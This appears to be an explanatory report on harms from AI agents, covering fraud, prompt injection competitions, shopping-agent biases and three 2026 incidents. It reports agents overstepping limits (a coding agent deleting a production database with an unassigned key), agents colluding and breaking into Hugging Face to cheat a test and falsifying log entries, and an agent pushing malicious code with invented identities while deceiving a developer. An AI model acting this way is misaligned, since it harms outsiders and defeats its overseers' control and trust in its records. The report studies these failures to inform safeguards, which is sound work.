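A system can cause serious harm without agency. In 1980, as Mitchell and colleagues recount, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The danger came from what people might have done in response, since the computers themselves chose no strategy and launched nothing. The rent-setting algorithm blamed for higher American housing costs is a less dramatic case, in which many minor decisions may have added up to a large harm.

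Agency is not sufficient for serious harm either. AlphaGo finds its own way to win, pursues a measurable objective and plans many moves ahead, but by itself it can only affect a game of Go. The harm a system can do also depends on what it can access. Stein argues that an agent's underlying model determines its tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions. A misaligned agent without tools might still deceive its user, but it could not empty a bank account.

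Treating agency as a multiplier is more plausible. An agent's potential for harm depends on its capabilities, what it can reach and how much it does before anyone intervenes, and greater agency mainly increases the last of these. The multiplier is sometimes weak because a system with little agency does harm through the people who act on its output. If they accept whatever it produces, removing them from the process changes little. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent that earns money may be about as risky when it needs a single click of approval as when it needs none.

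Averaging can obscure how these factors interact. *MI9* (2025), a framework for controlling agents while they run, gives each agent an "Agency-Risk Index":

ARI = (autonomy + adaptability + continuity) / 3

Each of the three terms is the sum of four scores from 0 to 3, divided by 12, so it lies between 0 and 1. An agent with no autonomy but full adaptability and continuity would score 0.67 overall. An agent with full autonomy and continuity but no adaptability would get the same score, though it might need very different controls. Separate ratings, like those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, preserve the difference between the two agents.

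Multiplying the factors would not be quite right either, because they affect one another. A more capable agent may find ways to get access that nobody gave it, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about agents escaping the environments meant to confine them. AI is also helping produce more tools for agents. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool packages in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

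Agency matters most for loss of oversight. To actively evade correction, an agent must be able to take several connected steps without a person carrying them out, so this route to catastrophe requires at least some agency. Not every route does, since a person could plan and carry out the actions and use a model only for expertise. Among present harms, the degree of agency is a reasonable guide to the risk of unauthorised purchases and deleted files, but a poor guide to the risk of biased scoring. Both kinds of risk therefore rise with agency when an agent causes the harm by acting and its capability and access are held constant, but the degree of agency is not a valid way to rank AI systems by danger in general.

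### Does "agency" excuse the people behind the software?

Critics who think the word "agent" hides the people behind the software would object to the ratings even if they were accurate. Chan and colleagues discuss writers who call AI agency a myth, partly because the idea also hides the often exploited workers whose labour AI depends on. A related worry is the "responsibility gap", in which engineers are far removed from the consequences of what they design. If a company can say that its agent chose the wrong ticket, it may seem that nobody at the company was responsible for the choice.

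Chan and colleagues, who separate agency from responsibility, share these worries. They also look beyond individuals to economic incentives and company culture, which can push a developer to release a system too early. But they draw the opposite conclusion about the word "agency". Some scholars have written that designers control how their software behaves, which Chan and colleagues think is misleading for systems that learn their own ways of achieving a goal. They argue that people who rule out agency in software will not be able to recognise when they are giving up their own agency.

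The reply is logically sound, since a person can be responsible for something without controlling its every move. It does less to address the worry about how the word affects an audience, because a company's press office doesn't have to follow a research paper's careful definition. The paper cites one reassuring survey, in which people asked about fictional robots tended to hold the developers morally responsible. It is less clear whether they would do the same for a shopping agent they had instructed themselves.

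Ratings of autonomy could make human decisions easier to see. If the level is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue, a level 5 rating shows that somebody removed the step at which a user could object. But more than one party may have made that choice. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as the joint result of the model, the product and the user. When an agent buys the wrong ticket without asking, the developer may have trained it to ask too rarely, the deployer may have offered a setting that skips approval, and the traveller may have turned it on.

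## What harm do agents cause to consumers and firms today?

AI agents can lose people money, leak private data and buy the wrong things, but how often they do so outside tests is largely unknown. Official statistics cover crimes in which someone used any kind of AI, not just agents. Most direct evidence on agents comes from experiments, which show how an agent behaves in a situation researchers set up, such as a visit to a fake shop, but not how many customers' agents end up in such situations.

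### Fraud

People reported losing $893 million in 2025 to internet crimes involving AI, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts 22,364 such complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Scams involving AI made up about 7% of all investment scam losses reported to the FBI, about 2% of romance scam losses, and about 1% of losses to business email compromise, in which a criminal might pose as a company's chief executive to obtain a payment.

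Few of these crimes need an agent. A criminal can clone a relative's voice, or have a chatbot write an email posing as the chief executive, and do the rest by hand. The figures also don't show how many victims would have lost money to the same scam without AI. But the FBI thinks its totals may be too low, and a victim may never learn that AI wrote the messages.

Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent could run a long confidence trick by itself. In romance-baiting scams, a criminal builds a relationship with a victim and then proposes a fake investment. The gangs behind these scams rely on trafficked or coerced workers, who each handle dozens of conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI agent with human operators in such conversations. Participants trusted the agent more and did what it asked 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the humans. Complying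 with a request in a study is easier than handing over one's savings, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than the 46% itself.

Criminals can also deceive the agents that people use. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an ordinary errand, such as booking a rental, leads them to a fraudulent website. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites in 26 languages, mostly from real sites that victims or authorities had reported, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Every scam site displayed a warning sign before the last step. If the agent took that step anyway, for example by paying or entering a password, the researchers counted it as deceived, whatever it told the user afterwards. In a second test, they asked each agent directly whether the site was a scam.

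| Model | Deceived by scam sites | Completed legitimate tasks | Recognised scams when asked | Called legitimate sites scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

The other two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, had deception rates between 18% and 26%.

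The agents evidently did not use everything they had learned about scams during tasks. Sometimes an agent noted a suspicious condition but went ahead, treating the user's request as permission to accept it. One agent sent a $150 deposit to a private owner through Zelle, an American money-transfer service, although the website stated that the deposit would not count towards the rental. Agents proceeded on 28% of the sites that requested a payment but only 2% of those that requested login details. A one-sentence warning made agents harder to deceive but also less likely to finish legitimate tasks, so a deployer that adds one may annoy honest customers.

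The test may overstate the agents' performance, because about half of the original sites did not show the warning sign and the researchers added it. Outside the test, a fake shop may show no warning sign until the goods fail to arrive. However, the test did not include the most capable models of late 2026, which might do better.

When an agent pays a criminal, the user loses the money first, and recovering it usually depends on acting quickly. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. A user whose agent has paid a fake shop may not notice for weeks. Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a group of global banks fears AI shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. The banks have an interest in this forecast, since they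 have to handle many of the disputes when payments go wrong.

### Privacy leaks and hidden instructions

An agent that reads its user's email also reads messages from strangers. In a **prompt injection** attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

The attack works because the user's request, the scaffolding's prompts and the contents of a web page all enter the language model as the same kind of input. A model that has learned to follow instructions may not distinguish between instructions from different sources. An agent can leak data this way only if it can read material from outsiders, access private information and send that information somewhere, all of which a useful email assistant does every day.

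The AI security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, to find out how often such attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

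In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final message to the user. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including some against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. These rates rank the models only roughly, because participants could choose where to concentrate their efforts and most models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The models all date from 2025, so today's agents may be more or less resistant.

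Dziemian and colleagues consider the results an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent. The participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a criminal would usually have to guess. But a low success rate can still be dangerous, because a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts worked would be

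1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 39%.

At an 8.5% success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one. For the same reason, a message that works once may work against many people who use the same model. Some of the competition's strategies worked against several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

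Gray Swan sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes also contributed to the study, which makes it more credible than a typical vendor's report.

Agents can also leak data without an attacker. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate their work, gives an example in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026): an agent that manages an inbox might share passwords or confidential emails by mistake. The DRCF does not estimate how often this happens.

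Much of the harm from such a leak would fall on people who never chose to use an agent. An inbox contains other people's addresses, contracts and medical news, and the senders may never learn that an agent leaked this information. A firm whose inbox is leaked may also lose trade secrets and have to answer to its customers and the data protection regulator.

### Bad purchases and wrong answers

An agent can cost its user money even when nobody attacks it. The models in Visa's shopping test failed in about two out of five runs, but the test did not show how much worse off a customer would have been. Studies that vary one feature of a shop at a time show more clearly what goes wrong.

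*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports randomised trials in which agents chose between products in a simulated shop. The researchers shuffled the products, changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "sponsored". A product's position on the page greatly changed the agents' choices, though it should not matter to a buyer who can read the whole page, and different models favoured different positions. Some agents also chose products that cost more or had lower ratings. These errors became rarer as the gap in price or rating grew, so an agent is probably more likely to overpay for a flight by $10 than by $200.

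Small errors can add up because many customers' agents may make the same ones. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) emphasises that agents' biases are uniform and consistent. Human shoppers make varied mistakes, but thousands of agents built on one model may all prefer the first product on the list. A platform can then sell the first position to the highest bidder, and a seller can learn which descriptions attract agents, even if neither understands the bias.

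Speed can similarly matter more than quality. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents represented customers and businesses such as restaurants and building contractors, the customers' agents tended to accept the first offer. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites this experiment as showing that response speed had 10 to 30 times the advantage of quality. An honest business that takes an hour to prepare a better offer would lose the sale, so this tendency harms competing businesses as well as customers.

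Manipulative web design is another danger. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research in which such designs steered agents more readily than they steered people. A shopper who uses an agent to avoid a website's tricks could therefore end up worse off.

It is harder to show that steering leaves people with things they value less. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books much more often when a conversational AI promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search results. The researchers then let participants choose between keeping the book and taking $1. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, so the extra persuasion had no clear effect on how much people wanted what they had picked. But an e-book is a cheap and fairly harmless purchase, so the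 result may not carry over to insurance or a loan.

British regulators have done more to analyse these risks than to measure them. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK Competition and Markets Authority warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" if its deployer earns more from some products than from others. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that manages a household's shopping, subscriptions and finances. The agent might search only part of the market without telling the customer, switch them to an unsuitable energy tariff, or recommend a supplier because of a hidden incentive. The customer would pay more and might never find out why.

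The DRCF, to which the CMA belongs, is also concerned about how fast agents act. An agent can compare products, accept a seller's terms, pay and share personal data with other companies almost simultaneously, so the user doesn't see these as separate decisions. The traveller in the flight example might have refused a non-refundable fare if the agent had paused before paying. The DRCF also describes "choice outsourcing", in which people leave so much of their shopping to agents that firms compete to be chosen by agents instead of offering the best product or price.

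Firms' own agents can harm customers by giving them false information. The CMA includes invented facts among the errors that could become costly once agents act independently, and the DRCF gives the example of an agent that wrongly refuses a refund. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible if its agent does something illegal. But customers who believe what the agent tells them have no reason to complain, so they bear the loss. Firms lose money when their agents are too generous with refunds. They can also lose much more than the price of a purchase, as when an agent deleted a database at the software company PocketOS.

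The CMA and DRCF analyses date from March 2026, when most consumer shopping agents still asked for confirmation before acting. The risks have become more immediate as personal agents have spread, and the four regulators issued a joint statement about these agents on October 30, according to the CMA.

### What the figures miss

Nobody has a complete count of the harm that agents cause, and the cases that become public are a biased sample. Even ordinary fraud is hard to count. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes two surveys in which few victims had reported the scam to the federal government or local police. Many of those who had not reported it did not expect a report to help them get their money back.

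Estimates of total scam losses vary widely with the method. The polling company Gallup estimates that scams cost Americans $68 billion in 2025 (Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*). That is more than four times the US Federal Trade Commission's figure of $15.9 billion (quoted in Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*).

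Experian's survey found that nearly one in five people had lost money to online fraud in the past year. In Gallup's survey, only about one in ten American adults said that they or someone in their household had fallen for a scam. The companies may have surveyed different populations and asked different questions, but Experian also sells fraud prevention, so it benefits when people worry about fraud.

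AI's share of these losses is even less certain. In a Gallup survey of 5,173 Americans, 12% of the scams involved AI or deepfakes, according to a Chinese news report, 极目新闻's *2025年约一成美国人遭诈骗共损失680亿美元* (2026). That figure depends on what the victims noticed, and a well-written AI message is harder to identify than a clumsy fake video.

Harm from agents is even harder to record, because someone has to notice it, trace it to the agent and report it. A company soon notices that its database is gone, but a traveller probably won't notice paying $10 too much for a flight, and a successful prompt injection may leave no sign in the agent's final message. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent sudden, dramatic failures, so counting news stories would be a poor way to decide which harms are most common.

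Experiments avoid this bias but leave out how often the dangerous situation occurs. For payments to scam sites, the missing quantity is easy to see:

losses = purchases × chance of reaching a scam site × chance that the agent pays × average payment

ScamWorld measures only the chance that an agent pays once it is on a scam site, because every run begins there. If one purchase in 10,000 began on a scam site, deception rates of 11% to 35% would lead to between 11 and 35 fraudulent payments per million purchases. If agents reached such sites ten times as often, there would be ten times as many fraudulent payments. The companies that run shopping agents are best placed to find out how often agents reach scam sites, since they can see which sites their agents visit and what they pay for there.

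## Do everyday agent failures and losses of oversight have the same causes?

Three incidents in 2026 help test whether everyday agent failures and losses of oversight have the same causes. In April, a coding agent deleted a small company's database, an everyday failure that hurt the business and its customers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an agent being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked a real software project. The July incidents were temporary losses of oversight, because the agents acted against outsiders over several days before anyone stopped them.

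### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers depended on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that a single command to the hosting company Railway destroyed the database and its backups.

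The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before they go live. According to a post on bubbles.town, it ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The key was meant for managing web domains, but it could also delete live data. Railway did not require confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the database.

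The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have intervened in time. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blames the surrounding systems more than the model and points out that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that Railway's chief executive helped restore data.

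The public account comes mainly from Crane and partly from the agent. Crane writes that, when asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This suggests that the model could state the rules, but it doesn't show why the model broke them, because a language model's explanation of an earlier action is new text and may be wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises caution about the details that came from the chatbot.

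### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report.

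OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was told that it would fail if it used any method other than exploiting one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that this rule made about 30–40% of the tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could pass off a forbidden solution as a permitted one.

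The agents had inferred from a research paper that an automated scorer would check their records for cheating, but OpenAI did not use one. They could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out by forbidden means.

The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, so confusion about the rules does not explain it. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they generally tended to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that declined because it judged the activity malicious.

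Some agents gave up their own chance of passing in order to gather information for the others, so pressure to complete an assigned task cannot fully explain what they did. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for some of this behaviour, but the investigators did not examine the training.

OpenAI had some warning. It says heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4 in an internal system the agents were using to communicate. The company opened a security investigation, paused several evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the system on July 6, which erased the messages. It let experiments restart on July 7, and by the next evening new agents had set up another message board. On July 11 they got deep into Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on July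 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Wijk and colleagues traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

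The records were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running this model had taken part in the attack. The model made several errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

### The AISI test

AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge: to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions.

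In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that when an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the code an honest mistake and kept trying until the run ended. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

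AISI had made some of this possible. It had intentionally given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. Some prompts also wrongly ruled out the intended solution, and AISI had not explicitly told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But these mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

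The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and such monitoring could have stopped the agent sooner. Staff used stored transcripts to work out what had happened, and AISI then scanned about 40,000 older ones for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

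Such scans can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January, and Anthropic didn't find them until August.

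### Did Mythos 5 make a mistake?

Mythos 5's recorded reasoning often described the maintainer as a simulated person in the test. If this had simply been a mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from shortly before the attack and added statements implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With about four added statements, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue, it attacked in every replay, even with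 16 added statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", because its clearly invalid inferences all supported continuing with the task. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers also use these assistants. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the attack from its middle onwards, Mythos 5 gave up without being told to only 2% of the time. In another experiment, researchers gave the model evidence that the targets were real, and it gave up only 5% of the time, according to the same article. AISI cautions that the reasoning may have justified what the model was already doing, without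 causing it.

Several models had this problem. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and none for Opus 5.5. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped lower the rates, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test, as XenoSpectrum reports.

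### Which causes recur?

The table compares possible causes of the three incidents with those of an unwanted purchase, such as a ticket for the wrong day. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, and the ones for PocketOS are the least certain.

| Possible cause | PocketOS | Hugging Face | AISI test | Unwanted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Yes: a key for managing domains could delete live data | Partly: agents also obtained access that nobody had given them | Yes: agents had open internet access | Yes, if the agent can spend freely |
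| Vague or faulty instructions | Unclear | No: the rules were explicit | Partly: some prompts were wrong and none explicitly ruled out deception | Often |
| Pressure to complete the task | Probably: a credential problem was in the way | Yes: many tasks were impossible | Yes: the task was hard and sometimes seemed impossible | Possibly, if nothing suitable is on sale |
| Weak isolation | Yes: the agent could reach live data from a test environment | Yes: separate agents could communicate | Yes, by design | Rarely: the agent has to reach real shops |
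| Slow detection | No: nobody could have reacted in nine seconds | Probably: agents had used such message boards in training since May | Yes: it took up to three days | Often, especially for small overpayments |
| Conduct the agent had reason to know was unwanted | Probably | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

Excessive permissions are the clearest link between the everyday failures and the AISI test. A traveller who gives an agent an unrestricted payment card makes the same kind of mistake as a company that leaves a powerful key in an unrelated file. A spending limit or a narrower key would reduce the damage even if the agent's judgement did not improve. At Hugging Face, however, the agents had access partly because they had gone looking for credentials.

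Missing checks also recur across these cases, but the checks would have to work at different speeds. Preventing the PocketOS deletion would have required a confirmation step beforehand, whereas monitoring could have stopped the AISI agent at any point over several days. A traveller whose agent makes purchases may need both, approving expensive ones in advance and getting an alert after cheap ones.

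Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together test incidents that involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, AISI enabled internet access on purpose, and Anthropic and Meta connected agents to the internet by accident. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said. This is better evidence that the incidents share a remedy, monitoring, than that they share a cause.

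Vague instructions explain many bad purchases but little of the July attacks. A traveller who does not mention refunds may get a non-refundable ticket, which one more sentence in the instructions could prevent. OpenAI's agents already had a clear rule and worked hard to get around it.

Pressure to complete a task plausibly links everyday failures to losses of oversight. Suppose a user asks an agent for a Friday flight to Chicago under $400, and there isn't one. An agent that has learned to finish whatever it starts might buy a Saturday ticket or exceed the budget instead of reporting that the task is impossible. This would be a much milder version of what happened in ExploitGym, where agents with impossible tasks searched for ways to cheat.

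Another possible link comes from the ScamWorld experiments, where agents sometimes fell for scam sites that the same models recognised when asked directly. Similarly, Mythos 5 answered correctly when asked about the maintainer, but attacked when it continued the task with the same information. The mechanisms may still differ, since the shopping agents were carrying out the user's request, while Mythos 5 attacked people its user had never mentioned.

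### Errors and misaligned goals

The strongest objection to the claim of shared causes is that an agent that makes an error responds differently to correction than one with a misaligned goal. An agent makes an error when it is trying to do what its user wants but gets a fact or a judgement wrong. It has a misaligned goal when it pursues something that the people responsible for it do not want. If a user tells a flight-booking agent "that's the wrong Friday", a mistaken agent can use the message to find the right flight. An agent whose training has led it to maximise completed bookings may instead look for a way around the correction, because it is an obstacle to completing the booking.

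A safeguard that works well against errors can fail against a misaligned agent because the agent can keep trying, just as a persistent criminal can succeed with prompt injections that rarely work. A restriction that blocks 99% of harmful attempts would stop almost every agent that makes one careless attempt, but an agent that made 200 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of getting past it at least once, unless monitoring caught it first.

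The July incidents provide some evidence for this. When OpenAI replaced the system that agents had used to communicate, new agents found another way to communicate within two days. Activity logs are similarly more dependable after an error, because a mistaken agent has no reason to alter them. OpenAI's agents did have a reason, because they were trying to fool a scorer. The instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most replays, but not all.

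However, the incidents are hard to sort into errors and misaligned goals. The PocketOS agent was apparently trying to fix a problem for its user, but it responded to an obstacle by finding a key that nobody had given it for the task. Mythos 5 was still pursuing the task AISI had set, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its bias was probably towards completing assigned tasks, though they call this hard to analyse. OpenAI's agents come closer to having misaligned goals, because they valued a passing score over the skill the test was supposed to measure. None of the three accounts shows an agent with a lasting plan to gain power for itself, so oversight was evidently lost for a few days without one.

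Specialists often treat the two problems separately. In its October summary, AISI (2026) distinguishes failures of alignment from weaknesses in the test environment, and says the environment should prevent harm however a model behaves. The 2026 Singapore Consensus similarly treats misaligned goals as outside the scope of its companion report on managing agent risk. Separating them makes sense for practical advice, because a company can restrict an agent's access without knowing what goals its training produced. But following that advice would leave part of the catastrophic risk unaddressed.

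There is therefore good evidence that everyday failures and losses of oversight share the conditions that let an agent do harm, especially excessive access and missing checks. It is less certain that agents attempt harmful things for the same reasons in both cases. The three incidents are also a small and unrepresentative sample. People noticed them because they were dramatic, and two took place in hacking tests with safety filters off. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, nevertheless calls that attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. AISI is more cautious about its own incident, saying it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

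Evidence about training could answer more of the question. METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the same training made one agent force through a purchase and another attack a stranger's software, the two failures would share a cause in the model as well as in its surroundings. AISI's researchers suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check.

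## How would an identifier for an AI agent work?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) note that nothing in the traffic pointed to OpenAI, and that the companies made the connection only when their separate investigations converged. An agent identifier would accompany an agent's actions, much as a tail number stays on an aircraft, so that a shop, a bank or an investigator could find out which agent had acted and who ran it.

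### The parts of an ID

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID with two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string of characters that refers to one agent instance. The attributes are any information that could help others decide how to deal with that instance. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues call a similar collection of information an agent card.

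The identifier could take the form *system:instance*, such as "flightbuyer2:7c41e9" for the flight-buying agent. Every customer's copy would share "flightbuyer2", but only one traveller's copy would have "7c41e9". If a criminal takes over that traveller's agent with instructions hidden in a web page, the booking site needs to block it without shutting out the others.

The deployer has to decide when a new instance begins. Chan and colleagues would issue a new identifier when the user opens a new session, but keep the old one when the user reloads a saved session, because earlier incidents may still be relevant. If the user has the agent redo a step and then continues from both versions, each branch would get its own identifier with a link to the original. Deployers would miss some cases. For example, if a user built an agent from models at two companies, neither company would see the whole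 agent.

The attributes fall into four categories:

- **Behaviour**, such as earlier incidents in which the agent was involved
- **Properties**, such as test results or a system card, which is a developer's description of an AI system and its risks
- **Context**, such as the deployer's standing instructions to the agent, or its memory
- **Relations**, such as which agent created this one and which agents it has created

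An attribute can apply to one instance of an agent, all the instances a particular user runs, or a whole product. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start with a system card, a database of incidents and links between agents and the agents they create. The list in the visibility paper is much longer, and few people would want to share everything on it to buy a flight. It includes the agent's goal, tools and permissions, how easily a person can oversee it, and the identities of its user, developers and compute provider.

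Websites already have several ways to recognise visitors, but none of them can follow one agent instance from site to site.

| Existing tool | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Which customer is acting | Which of the customer's agents is acting |
| API token (a code that gives software access to a service) | Which user or device is using that service | What the same agent does at other services |
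| Watermark (a hidden signal in text or images) | That AI produced the content | Which agent produced it |
| System card | How a system works and how it performed in tests | Which copy of the system is acting |
| IP address | Which internet connection the agent is using | Which agent is using it, since addresses can change and several users can share one |

Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that malfunctions and starts to spam online forums. A forum could cancel the agent's API token, but the agent could move on to the next forum. If the agent had an ID, each forum could report it to the deployer, which would see several complaints about the same agent and could shut it down. This would help with both a minor nuisance and a more serious loss of oversight, if the deployer responds.

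### Where the ID appears and who can read it

The visibility paper leaves the main design choices open, including which outputs should carry an identifier. A request to a booking site can include it in a header, a line of data that travels with the request. An image would need a watermark, which a determined user may be able to remove. Not every action needs an identifier. A purchase probably does, but a request for computing power might need one only above a certain size.

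Someone also has to decide who can read the ID. When an agent buys a flight, that could be the bank, the airline, the payment service or all three, and each could see different information. The airline might learn only that the agent has passed a security test, while a regulator could also see who its user is. This protects some of the user's privacy, although a company that learns the user's name could still pass it on.

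Finally, the identifier can be more or less specific. A label that means only "an AI agent did this" would be enough to warn people that they are not talking to a human, or to count how many purchases agents make, but an investigator following up a complaint needs to know which instance acted.

Users and deployers may have little reason to volunteer an ID, so other parties would probably have to ask for one. In the ID paper, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs in settings where agents can have large effects, such as financial transactions and contact with people. They would allow services to slow down agents without IDs, but not to exclude them. Visa and Mastercard have since developed their own ways to recognise shopping agents.

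### Signatures and forgeries

Anyone can type a string of characters into a web request, so an identifier needs protection against forgery. The usual protection is a digital signature. The deployer's software generates two linked keys, which are very long numbers. The deployer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software uses the private key to calculate a signature for the ID, and the recipient uses the public key to check it:

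signature = Sign(private key, ID)

Check(public key, ID, signature) = valid or invalid

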